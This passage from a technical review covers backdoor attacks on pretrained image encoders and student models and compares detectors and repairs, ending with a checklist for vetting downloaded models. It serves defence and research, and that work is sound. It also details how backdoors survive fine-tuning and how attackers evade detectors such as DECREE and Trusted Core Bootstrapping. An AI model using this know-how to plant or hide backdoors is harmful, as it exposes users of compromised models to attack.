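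In the second experiment, Jin and colleagues compared saved versions of the encoder that had similar backdoor strength but different clean accuracy on the benign task, recognising aerial scenes. This was possible because the encoder learned the backdoor long before it learned the scenes. Versions with higher clean accuracy tended to have higher attack success after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. Jin and colleagues suggest that the two tasks come to share the same features, which makes the backdoor harder to erase. This fits the DAR result, but the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation, and the more accurate versions had also trained for longer. Hibernated Backdoor also learned the benign task fairly well, reaching 68% accuracy before fine-tuning, but still failed on RESISC.

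Jin and colleagues also derive a condition for success on a simulated student to carry over to the real one. It resembles the earlier margin condition for features, but applies to differences in weights. Let $M$ be the target's lead over its closest rival when the simulated student sees a triggered input. Let $d$ be the distance between the two students' weights, and let $C$ limit how much the scores can change per unit of that distance. The real student is certain to choose the target if

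$$M > \sqrt{2}\, C\, d$$

Jin and colleagues' upper limit on $d$ contains the factor $(1 + \eta\beta)^T$, where $T$ is the number of training steps and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If $\eta\beta$ is 0.01, the factor is about 21,000 after 1,000 steps, so the condition probably guarantees little about a long training run. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how clean training reactivates the backdoor, and they treat the experiments as the main evidence.

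### When Poison-then-Hide fails

More clean data did not remove the backdoor. In one test on the house-number task, the victim had about 201 times as many images as the attacker, and the attack still succeeded 55.3% of the time. Training fewer weights did not remove the backdoor either. In a single run with LoRA, which updated 2.54% of the parameters, the attack succeeded 55.0% of the time.

A large change in the style of the images did defeat the attack. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor for the digit 2 using SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and then tried MNIST, which has the same ten digits in handwriting.

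| Victim's training images | Test images | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.37% | 45.22% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 89.18% | 1.07% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten digits | 99.39% | 0.04% |

The student in the last row learned its task almost perfectly, so poor training can't explain the failure. An attacker has to anticipate what the victim's images will look like as well as which classes they will show.

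The backdoor can also disappear if the victim trains on clean, correctly labelled copies of the images the attacker poisoned. In one RESISC test, the attacker poisoned 919 images. When the victim's data included clean copies of all of them, the attack success rate fell to 0%, and with three quarters of them the flip rate was 6.4%. With a quarter or half of them, the average flip rate was between 45% and 50%, but the margins of error were almost as large as the averages, so the backdoor probably survived in some runs and vanished in others.

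A user can't rely on this, because the attacker doesn't disclose the images. Someone who trains on a large public dataset might include them by chance, but the backdoor may survive even then. In the first row of the house-number table, the victim's data included the collection the attacker had used, and the flip rate was still 45%.

### Seven defences against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences, mostly on ResNet-50 and RESISC. Two of them only look for a backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged none of ten clean models, none of five concealed encoders and one of five fine-tuned students. For that student, the real target was not among the five classes it ranked most suspicious. DECREE, which searches an encoder for a small pattern that makes the features of different images alike, flagged nothing. Both methods look for compact triggers, so a faint pattern spread over the whole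 image is hard for them to detect.

Fine-Pruning, MIMIC, MARTINI and CLIP-Inspector are meant to repair the model. MIMIC trains the suspect encoder to imitate a clean reference encoder. Jin and colleagues also ran MIMIC with a pruned copy of the suspect model as the reference, for defenders who have no clean encoder. MARTINI reconstructs a trigger and retrains the model to give correct answers when that trigger is present. CLIP-Inspector reconstructs a trigger from images unrelated to the task and uses it to detect backdoored CLIP models and repair them.

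| Repair | Success rate after repair | Clean accuracy after repair | Success rate after further clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, encoder | 0.2% | Not yet trained for the task | 60.5% |
| Fine-Pruning, student | 20.1% | 61.7% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, encoder, clean reference | 0.3% | Not reported | 19.9% |
| MIMIC, encoder, pruned reference | 3.8% | Not reported | 47.5% |
| MIMIC, student, clean reference | 0.3% | Not reported | 6.7% |
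| MIMIC, student, pruned reference | 2.9% | Not reported | 25.1% |
| MARTINI | 99.9% | 62.0% | 81.5% |
| CLIP-Inspector (CLIP only) | 2.2% | 95.1% | Not reported |

Without repair, the ResNet-50 student had an attack success rate of 87.1% and a clean accuracy of 92.9%. After Fine-Pruning and MIMIC, further training on clean data partly restored the backdoor. These repairs seem to have suppressed the trigger's effect without removing everything that produced it. A user who fine-tunes a repaired model therefore can't rely on a check made before fine-tuning.

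MIMIC gave the best lasting result on ResNet-50, but only when it had a truly clean encoder to imitate. A user who has such an encoder could usually adapt that encoder instead.

MARTINI reduced accuracy by about 30 points without weakening the attack. The appendix describes applying it to a fine-tuned model, but the reported starting figures match those for the encoder before concealment (92.2% accuracy and 99.5% attack success), so the test may not have used the model a victim would end up with.

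DeDe filters inputs instead of repairing the model. It trains a decoder to reconstruct images from their features and rejects images that the decoder reconstructs badly. DeDe accepted only 21% of clean images on ResNet-50 and 11% on CLIP. It lowered the attack success rate from 87.1% to 17.7% on ResNet-50 and from 53.4% to 7.0% on CLIP, but among the inputs it accepted, the attack still succeeded 95.6% and 66.0% of the time. The share of clean inputs a filter accepts matters as much as the share of attacks it stops, because a filter that rejected everything would bring the attack success rate to zero.

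CLIP-Inspector was the clear exception. It flagged all five compromised CLIP models, and its repair reduced the attack's success rate to roughly chance level with little or no loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues had to adapt it because its developers designed it for models in which the user trains only the prompts. They report no results for clean CLIP models, and so no false-alarm rate, and they don't show whether the backdoor returns after further training. CLIP-Inspector still has the strongest result among the seven, but it doesn't help someone using ResNet-50.

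### Training safely from a suspect encoder

A user can try to identify parts of the encoder that are safe to keep, instead of looking for the backdoor. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces Trusted Core Bootstrapping for users who trust neither their encoder nor their training data.

The method first selects a few training images that sit in the main cluster of their class at several layers and keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. It expands these into a larger set of images that are probably clean. It then disturbs the encoder's normalisation settings so that the classifier performs badly, and uses this set to learn which channels do most to restore performance. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the rest. Finally, it trains the reset channels and a new classifier, gradually adding images that appear safe until it has used 90% of the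 data.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested the method against five attacks on encoders, including BadEncoder, in 17 combinations of attack, encoder and task. When only the encoder was compromised, the attack success rate fell below 7% in every case. But in two of the 17, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence.

Accuracy rose in nine cases and fell in eight. All nine gains were on traffic signs and house numbers. The undefended student trained only its classifier, and training some of the encoder probably helped on these datasets. The largest loss was on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images. Accuracy there fell from 76.6% to 55.2%, though the method reduced BadEncoder's success from 98.5% to 4.3%.

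Much of this loss of accuracy seems to come from treating the user's data as untrusted. In a separate test, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues filtered the encoder using a clean fifth of the user's data, then trained the reset channels and classifier. Accuracy on STL-10 was 76.3%, almost the same as without a defence, and BadEncoder succeeded only 0.9% of the time. A company that took its own staff photographs is closer to this situation, so it could skip the search for clean images and use only the part of the method that filters the encoder.

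The method also requires fairly little compute. With 50,000 small images and a ResNet-18 encoder, it took about 18 minutes and just over 5 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The five attacks did not include the original latent backdoor or Poison-then-Hide. The BadEncoder results suggest the defence might also remove the latent backdoor, because both attacks match triggered inputs to the features of a target class. Poison-then-Hide and DAR may be harder to remove, since the defence keeps the channels that are most useful for clean images, and both attacks appear to tie the backdoor to such channels. The experiments measure attack success only at the end of the defence's own training, so they don't show whether the backdoor would return if the user trained the model again.

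An attacker who knows the defence can defeat part of it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues simulated an attacker with access to the encoder and the training data. The attacker computed a faint trigger to match the target's average features at several layers, then poisoned the data with it. When the trigger could change each pixel by at most 4 on the 255-point scale, the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time despite the defence. At a limit of 12, it succeeded 21.5% of the time. At 16, it succeeded 92.5% of the time, because the defence had accepted 38 poisoned images into its trusted seed. This attack exploits the selection of training images, so it would not work in the same way against a company that uses only its own photographs.

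## Checking a model when the target label is unknown

Most methods for finding a backdoor in a finished model test its labels one at a time, so they can't test for a target the teacher has no label for. An assessor can either search the teacher's features without using labels, or build a student that includes the target and test the student.

### How Neural Cleanse tests a label

Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method from 2019, looks for a label that the model assigns to arbitrary images after an unusually small change. It usually takes a large alteration to make a clean traffic-sign model classify an arbitrary image as a speed-limit sign, but a small sticker is enough if the model has a backdoor for that label.

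For each label $t$, the defender searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that send clean images to that label. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, describe the objective as a classification loss plus a constraint on the trigger. With a penalty on the size of the mask, it is

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \ \sum_x \ell\big(t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

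Here $A$ stamps the pattern on image $x$ as before, $f$ is the model under test, and $\ell$ is low when the model outputs $t$. The last term adds up the entries of the mask. The attacker in the earlier trigger search chose the mask in advance, but the defender has to find it.

The search returns a pattern for almost every label, since a large enough pattern can push a clean model to any answer. Neural Cleanse therefore checks whether one label needs a much smaller mask than the rest. Suppose five labels need masks of 20, 95, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 7.4. The 20-pixel mask is 80 below the median, so its anomaly index is 80 divided by 7.4, or 10.8, which is above the usual threshold of 2.

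Neural Cleanse needs several labels to compare. With only two, both mask sizes are equally far from the median and the anomaly index is always 0.67, so the method can't flag a model that only sorts scans into "tumor" and "no tumor".

It is also slow, because it runs a separate search for each label. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 250 classes takes over eight days, or about 46 minutes per class. At that rate, searching the 2,622 labels of VGG-Face would take about twelve weeks and would still not cover an office worker who isn't among them.

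### What happens when the student has the label

Neural Cleanse recovered the wrong pattern from Yao and colleagues' face-recognition student model. They suggest, only as an intuition, that it failed because it searches from the pixels all the way to the label and so can't detect a manipulation that ends at an internal layer.

The explanation seems incomplete. In the student, adding the real trigger to an image does produce the target's label, so the search could return it. But the student classifies a whole region of features as the target, and many patterns may produce features in that region. The size penalty favours the smallest of these patterns, which may not be the attacker's. Recovering a different pattern also doesn't mean the test failed, because the verdict depends on the size of the mask. Yao and colleagues don't report an anomaly index, so it is unclear whether Neural Cleanse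 would have flagged their student.

Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) give a clearer demonstration in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They planted a backdoor in an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, using a photograph of the digit 1 from a house-number dataset as the target. They then trained classifiers for three tasks on this encoder and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and ABS. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find ones that may control a backdoor, then recovers a trigger and scores how well it works.

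| Classifier's task | Includes the target? | Clean accuracy | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Yes | 69% | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL-10 | No | 76% | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| German traffic signs | No | 82% | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both methods flagged the encoder when the task included the target and missed it when the task didn't. The first row is evidence against Yao and colleagues' intuition, since this attack also ends at the features. However, Neural Cleanse only just passed its threshold. In a timing test on more encoders, with a digit 1 as the target, Neural Cleanse missed one encoder and ABS missed none.

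The two misses are a little surprising, because a student without the digit 1 might still send most triggered images to one wrong class, as with NeuBA's preset vectors. Feng and colleagues don't report which labels the triggered images received on those two tasks, so the scans may have missed a working backdoor that the attacker never intended.

### DECREE: a search that needs no label

The same paper introduces DECREE, which scans the encoder directly. It looks for a small pattern that makes the features of different images alike, which means removing the spread described earlier. It doesn't need the offset, so the assessor doesn't have to know whose features the triggered images resemble.

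Feng and colleagues based the method on a comparison of two encoders on 1,024 random images. In the clean encoder, the average cosine similarity between the images' features was 0.22, and stamping the trigger on every image raised it only to 0.29. In the backdoored encoder, stamping the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99. The images still differed everywhere outside the trigger, but the backdoored encoder had almost stopped responding to those differences.

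The assessor starts with some clean images and a random mask and pattern. DECREE stamps the pattern on a batch of $N$ images, runs them through the encoder and compares the features of every pair. It then adjusts the mask and pattern to solve

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \lVert m \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{p=1}^{N} \sum_{q=1}^{N} s\big(F(x'_p), F(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $F(x'_p)$ gives the features of the $p$-th stamped image. (In the paper's own stamping formula, the mask marks the pixels to keep, so minimising it would enlarge the trigger. The text and results make clear that the aim is a small one.)

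Finally, DECREE divides the size of the mask by the largest possible size for that image format and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. The images it uses can come from the encoder's training data or from an unrelated collection. Scans normally used 1,000 images, but 50 gave almost the same result in one test. DECREE runs only one search per encoder, so a scan took 15 to 20 seconds. Neural Cleanse and ABS each took roughly 3 to 10 minutes, plus more than an hour to train a classifier for them to scan.

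DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. The encoders tested included versions of CLIP and encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions instead of an image. Different captions have different features, so the features of the triggered images probably clustered less tightly.

These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. For attacks with an image as the target, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, and the standard trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. DECREE also worked on triggers with other positions, textures and sizes, including a square covering 19% of the image. Green and purple squares gave relative mask sizes of 0.082 and 0.081, not far below the threshold.

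DECREE's main limitation is that it assumes the trigger is a fixed, compact patch. It missed CTRL, an attack that spreads its trigger over the whole image. The relative mask size in that test was about 0.23. DECREE also flagged none of the encoders altered by Poison-then-Hide. The success of DSBA contradicts an earlier argument by Feng and colleagues that triggers that cover the whole image or vary between images can hardly work on encoders. They made that argument after two such attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes.

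An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the encoder to keep the features of triggered images apart. The rows below show a test of this, each averaged over ten encoders.

| Weight on keeping features apart | Attack success rate | Relative size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.73% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 93.60% | 0.084 |
| 1 | 69.90% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 31.00% | 0.276 |

Evading the threshold of 0.1 lowered this attacker's success rate by about 30 percentage points. An intruder who can try more than once may accept that. A better attack might reduce this loss by spreading the features out within the region that the student assigns to the target, instead of just pushing them apart.

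The original latent backdoor uses a small fixed square as its trigger, which fits DECREE's assumption well. An assessor could remove the teacher's classification layer and scan the features that remain. Two inputs that match closely at layer 14 will usually still match at layer 15, so scanning the last layer before classification should also cover backdoors that match features at an earlier layer. The published tests cover encoders but not teachers like VGG-Face, so the assessor would first have to measure the mask sizes that clean teachers of that kind produce.

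### Searching in feature space

A trigger that warps or recolours an image may change every pixel, so a search for a small patch finds nothing useful. Wang and colleagues address this with FeatureRE, which limits the trigger's size in feature space instead of pixel space.

They observed that, in backdoored models, some neurons take nearly the same values for all triggered inputs, and that these values produce the target label whatever the other neurons do. If $m$ now marks those neurons and $a$ is the full list of features, the triggered inputs lie close to the set

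$$H = \{\, a : m \circ a = m \circ v \,\}$$

where $v$ holds the fixed values. Geometrically this is a flat surface: the marked features are fixed and the others can vary freely.

FeatureRE splits the model at its last convolutional layer. It trains a small image-to-image network to act as the trigger while searching for the neurons to mark. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the marked features must be nearly constant across images, and the set of marked neurons must be small. To test a label, FeatureRE overwrites the marked features of clean images with their average values from altered images. If the model then assigns that label to more than 80% of the clean images, FeatureRE flags the model. Wang and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 93% across four image collections and seven attacks.

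FeatureRE still needs labels, because it tests pairs of source and target classes. A student model whose classes are 65 employees has 4,160 pairs to test. FeatureRE also assumes that a backdoor has a small set of neurons of its own. This may not hold for a latent backdoor, which imitates all of the target's features at one layer. None of the seven attacks tested was a latent backdoor.

UNICORN extends the search to more types of trigger. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, describe a trigger as a patch in some transformed version of the image. For example, a colour filter may be a simple change once the image is expressed in suitable terms. With $\phi$ as the transformation and $\phi^{-1}$ as its reverse, the triggered input is

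$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1 - m) \circ \phi(x) + m \circ \Delta\big)$$

If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the ordinary stamping formula. UNICORN trains two networks to approximate $\phi$ and its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern. On one network trained on CIFAR-10, its recovered triggers worked 99.6% of the time for a patch attack, compared with 92.4% for those from Neural Cleanse, and 99.95% for a warping attack, compared with 61.9%.

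Wang and colleagues also ran UNICORN on encoders altered by BadEncoder, which is a more useful test for latent backdoors. Encoders have no labels, so for each suspected class, UNICORN searched for a trigger that made stamped images resemble one reference photograph in feature space. This is essentially the same search the attacker runs. The recovered patch appeared in the bottom right corner, where the real one was. On finished student models, the recovered triggers succeeded 97.0% of the time on average, compared with 97.9% for the real ones.

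A company could do the same with a teacher, using photographs of its own staff as references. But this experiment shows only that UNICORN can recover a trigger when the assessor already suspects the right class, because the three reference classes were the attacker's actual targets. The reported results don't cover other classes or clean encoders. Even in a clean teacher, some pattern may move images towards almost any reference, so an assessor would have to look for a person whose features are much easier to reach than everyone else's.

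### CLIP-Inspector and unrelated images

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) looks for faint triggers that cover the whole image. It is designed for companies that pay an outside provider to adapt CLIP to their task. The provider leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the text prompt for each image. A dishonest provider can put the backdoor in this extra network. The trigger then barely changes the image's features, but it moves the features of the class descriptions. Scanning the unchanged image encoder would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

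For each candidate class $c$, CLIP-Inspector searches for a single pattern $\delta$ that maximises the average lead of that class over its closest rival:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 4/255} \ \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \Big[\, l_c(x + \delta) - \max_{c' \neq c} l_{c'}(x + \delta) \Big]$$

Here $l_c$ is the model's similarity score for class $c$, and no pixel may change by more than 4 on the 255-point scale. The set $D$ contains 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the candidate classes. The backdoor is supposed to work on any input, so these images are enough and the assessor doesn't need the client's data.

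A class looks suspicious if its pattern often succeeds on other images and the search reaches a low loss. CLIP-Inspector standardises the success rate and the loss across the classes, then subtracts the second from the first. It standardises the difference again and flags the model if any class scores at least 2.

That default threshold may be unreliable. Jindal and colleagues tested 50 candidate classes per model. If a clean model's scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 50 would exceed 2 about 68% of the time. With five classes, the highest possible score is exactly 2. Real scores may not be normally distributed, but it would be safer to set the threshold using clean models with the same number of classes. The paper recommends a calibrated threshold when suitable models are available.

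CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly. The experiments used ten image collections and four attacks, so if there was one clean model per collection, labelling every model as backdoored would have been correct for 40 of the 50. A better measure is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. That probability was 97.3% for CLIP-Inspector and 49.5%, no better than guessing, for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse.

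The candidate list always included the real target, so these results don't show what happens when the assessor leaves it out. With CLIP, however, an assessor can add a class by writing its name. Jindal and colleagues report that the unmodified method also detected backdoors in CLIP's encoders, which is closer to the case of a compromised teacher.

### BARBIE and the competition between features

Some detectors rely on latent separability, the assumption that clean and triggered inputs form distinguishable groups in feature space. An attacker can undermine these detectors by moving the groups together. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, February 2025) instead measures how strongly one set of features dominates another.

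They split the network in two and take features $v_b$ and $v_k$, which lead the second part, $f_c$, to answer $b$ and $k$. Then they mix the two and find the smallest share of $v_k$ that changes the answer from $b$ to $k$:

$$\text{RCS}_{b \to k} = \min \beta \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_c\big((1 - \beta)\, v_b + \beta\, v_k\big) = k$$

RCS stands for relative competition score. Suppose the second part is linear and has only two labels, $b$ and $k$. With $v_b$, label $b$ leads by 8 points, and with $v_k$, label $k$ leads by 2. In the mixture, $b$ leads by $8(1 - \beta) - 2\beta$, which reaches zero at $\beta = 0.8$. The mixture has to be 80% $v_k$ before the answer changes, so $v_b$ dominates. Equal leads would give a score of 0.5.

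A trigger that works on every image has to override the rest of the image, so its features tend to dominate. In one example, the target label's average score was 0.65 with a fixed patch, while the averages shown for a clean model were 0.52 and 0.44. With triggers that each worked on only one image, the target's average fell to 0.17. BARBIE therefore treats both unusually high and unusually low scores as suspicious.

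The assessor can run BARBIE without any images. For each label, BARBIE searches for one set of features that produces the label and another that also suppresses the other labels. It then calculates scores for every ordered pair of labels and compares the individual scores, averages and overall distribution with those of clean models. The main tests used 60 clean models per dataset to define the normal range. Detection rates were mostly above 90%, and false alarms stayed below 4%.

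One of these tests comes close to a latent backdoor. To simulate an attacker who knows the defence, Zhang and colleagues added a mean squared error loss that matched the features of triggered inputs to those of clean images from the target class. Yao and colleagues used the same kind of objective. BARBIE still detected at least 99.69% of the models. However, the attackers trained these models with the target label present, and no user adapted them afterwards.

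Suppose a user builds a student from a compromised teacher by freezing every layer up to the matching layer and training the rest on clean data. BARBIE then has to split the network before the matching layer. If it splits at or after that layer, it examines only weights the user trained, which may show no sign of the backdoor. In the main tests, BARBIE split VGG-16 at layer 10, which would be early enough for a match at layer 14.

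Zhang and colleagues also scanned encoders together with the classifiers built on them. BARBIE detected 97.8% and 99.0% of the BadEncoder models on two tasks, with a false alarm rate of about 6%. It detected 74.4% and 86.0% of the models attacked with DRUPE, which makes the features of triggered images resemble those of clean images. BARBIE needs a classifier, so these results don't show that it can scan an encoder alone. It also needs clean models of the same kind, which a model-sharing platform is more likely to have than a small company.

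Results for the same detector can vary widely between papers. In these tests, Neural Cleanse flagged at most 20.6% of models with an ordinary patch backdoor that worked on all classes, but it missed only one encoder in the timing test by Feng and colleagues. The models and thresholds differed, so neither result can be used to predict how Neural Cleanse will perform on another model.

### Lessons from TrojAI

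The US programme TrojAI tested detectors from several teams on models that the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. Weight analysis was faster and worked best on small models when the detector had clean and backdoored examples to learn from, but its performance fell sharply on large, complex models.

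Weight analysis can also miss a latent backdoor by examining the wrong layers. Yu and colleagues' DFBScanner analyses only the final layer's weights. It takes about a millisecond per model and detected 97.17% of the backdoored models in their tests, with a false alarm rate of 0.95%. But a latent backdoor sits in earlier layers, so a clean result from DFBScanner would be almost no evidence that a model is free of one.

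False alarms were a persistent problem for TrojAI because clean models can have "natural" trojans. These are shortcuts learned from ordinary training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut, so finding one is useful, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

The programme also found that detectors easily overfitted to the models used to develop them. Many still worked on a new architecture but were very sensitive to the type of trigger and to training settings such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the benefit on unseen data varied.

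Less reliable backdoors were sometimes much harder to detect. TrojAI's large-language-model round normally included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four detectors had perfect scores on it. When the evaluators tried those detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, results varied greatly, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, a backdoor's reliability made little difference to detection. The language-model test was small, but it suggests that detectors could also miss a latent backdoor made from a single photograph, which may work only some of the time.

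A correctly recovered trigger may still mean little to a person. In a 2024 competition, 100 people chose from eight options to identify triggers that several methods had recovered from an image classifier. When a method developed under TrojAI had recovered the triggers, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture. A computed trigger needn't depict anything, so an assessor should judge it by its effect on the model.

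### An order of checks for a downloaded model

The following order puts the cheaper checks first. It is an inference from these results, and none of the papers tests the whole sequence.

1. **Check where the file came from.** Compare its checksum with the one from the original publisher. If a trustworthy copy is available, use that copy. Otherwise, compare the model's accuracy on its advertised task with the published figure.

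2. **Scan the features without labels.** Run DECREE or a similar search on the output of the last layer before classification. Run it on clean models of the same architecture too, if possible, to learn what mask sizes are normal. This takes little time and can reveal a compact trigger for a class that nobody has thought of.

3. **List the plausible targets.** For face recognition, the list might start with people who can open restricted doors or approve payments. For traffic signs, it should include stop signs even if the first version of the product won't recognise them. Collect several images of each, and use them as references for a search like the one UNICORN ran on encoders.

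4. **Build a trial student that includes those classes.** Freeze the layers that the publisher recommends, even if the final product will retrain them, because retraining could erase the backdoor before the scan. Include a few dozen classes so that the outlier tests have enough labels to compare. Then check that the student recognises each added class.

5. **Scan the trial student in more than one way.** Use one method that looks for small patches and another that allows faint changes across the whole image. If clean students are available for comparison, add BARBIE with the split well before the last frozen layer. At 46 minutes per label, Neural Cleanse would need about 38 hours for 50 classes, so it may be sensible to start with the most valuable targets.

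6. **Test any suspicious pattern on a clean counterpart.** If it works equally well on a student built from a clean teacher, a natural weakness is a more likely cause than tampering.

7. **Scan the final student again before using it.** Earlier scans may miss a backdoor that training activates, such as Poison-then-Hide. Repeat the scan whenever someone retrains the model or adds a class, because a new employee's label could be the one the attacker was waiting for.

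## Detecting triggered inputs from their activations

Scanning a model before use can miss a backdoor, so a company may also want to check each input as it arrives. Whenever the student classifies a face at the door, the company can record the activations at every layer and test whether they fit the student's predicted class. This doesn't require a list of suspected targets, because the company only compares each input with the predicted class. The check's detection rate is the share of triggered inputs it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags.

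### What a feature match leaves visible

Suppose a stranger wears the trigger in front of a student model whose teacher matches triggered inputs to an office worker at layer 14 of 16. If the stranger's features at that layer were identical to those from one of the worker's photographs, all later activations would be identical too, and no calculation on layers 14 to 16 could tell the two apart. Real matches are not exact, so those layers may still hold some trace of the attack. But many detectors look for inputs unusually far from the rest of their class, and a close match puts the stranger nearer the worker's average features than many of the worker's own photographs are.

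The layers before the match are harder to disguise, because a small trigger in one corner doesn't affect every convolutional feature. Even at layer 13 of VGG-Face, 115 of the 196 positions in the feature grid don't depend on the trigger, so the features there are exactly what the same teacher would produce for the stranger without it.

This signal has limits. Very early layers may not distinguish one person from another. A trigger spread over the whole image can alter the features everywhere. A small trigger can do the same in a vision transformer, because each layer can combine information from the whole image.

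If this argument is right, a close match should weaken detectors that read one late layer and do less harm to those that use middle layers or compare the features with the image itself. None of the following experiments used the original latent backdoor, but several test parts of the argument.

### Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures

Two methods from 2018 search training data for poisoned examples, and both rely on latent separability. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* argues that a backdoored network uses different features to give real and poisoned images the same label. The network labels real images of the target class by their own features, and poisoned images by the features of their original class together with the trigger.

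The defender trains a network on the untrusted data and records the activations at the last hidden layer. For each label, the defender compresses these activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means returns two groups even when the data is clean. The defender therefore has to judge whether the split is real. One measure is the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the other.

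Spectral Signatures, introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), gives each example a score instead. It also takes one label at a time, as *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out. The defender subtracts the label's average features $\bar{R}$ from the features $R_i$ of each example, then uses singular value decomposition to find the direction $v$ along which the examples differ most. The score of example $i$ is

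$$\tau_i = \big((R_i - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Suppose 95 clean examples have the value 0 along $v$ and five poisoned ones have the value 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean examples score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 90.25. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. In the original experiments, this often removed every poisoned example. The retrained network's error rate on triggered inputs was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

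Neither method can find a latent backdoor in the company's training data, because the company's photographs don't contain the trigger. Yao and colleagues list this among the attack's advantages. Activation Clustering would still split each employee's photographs into two groups, perhaps by whether they are wearing glasses, so a high score would be a false alarm.

The company could instead run both methods on inputs it has collected during use, grouped by the student's answer, but it would need enough triggered inputs to form a visible group. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that SCAn, a related statistical method, needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more, and by then an intruder could have entered the building dozens of times.

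The company would also do better to run Spectral Signatures on layers before the matching layer. The method measures how far inputs are from the average, and a latent backdoor puts triggered inputs close to that average at the matching layer. A successful attack could therefore give them some of the lowest scores there.

Saha and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested Spectral Signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, which also matches features. They specified which class contained the 100 poisoned images and allowed the method to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half. They attribute this to how close the poisoned images are to clean images of the target class in feature space.

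An experiment in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) comes closer to checking collected inputs. It applied Activation Clustering to sets of held-out images, some clean and some including triggered images. The silhouette scores of the two groups overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers. However, these triggers exploited weaknesses in normally trained models, so images that trigger a planted backdoor might be easier to separate from clean ones.

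### Beatrix and correlations between channels

Ma and colleagues' method, Beatrix, can check a single input for a trigger. It compares how strongly pairs of channels activate together against what is normal for the predicted class. The company needs access to the model's internal activations and a few clean images of each class (Ma and colleagues used 30).

Let $v$ be a matrix of activations at one layer, with a row for each channel and a column for each position in the image. Beatrix calculates the Gram matrix

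$$G = v v^{\mathsf{T}}$$

Each entry multiplies the activations of two channels at every position and adds up the results. For example, if two channels respond at different positions, with activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, their entry is 0. If both respond at the first position, it is 1. Each channel's average is the same in both cases, so a detector that used only averages would miss the difference.

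Beatrix also calculates higher-order versions, which raise each activation to a power $p$ before multiplying and take the $p$-th root afterwards. This gives more weight to strong activations. Performance levelled off once the method included orders up to four.

For each entry, Beatrix finds the median over the clean images of the predicted class and the median distance from it. The normal range extends ten of these distances on either side of the median. A value outside the range contributes its distance past the nearest limit, divided by that limit; any other value contributes 0. If the median is 50 and the median distance is 2, the range is 30 to 70, so a value of 84 contributes $(84 - 70)/70 = 0.2$. The input's score is the average contribution over all entries. The company sets the threshold using clean images, for instance at the score that 95% of them fall below.

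Once enough inputs have accumulated, Beatrix can also test whether the flagged and unflagged inputs assigned to each class follow clearly different distributions. This helps to identify the target class and discard false alarms.

| Attack | Model's task or type | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different trigger for each image | Traffic signs | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| A different trigger for each image | CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 4.8% |
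| Fixed patches | Traffic signs | 99.8% | 3.7% |
| Fixed patches | CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 2.9% |
| Reflections as triggers | Traffic signs | 98.5% | 1% |
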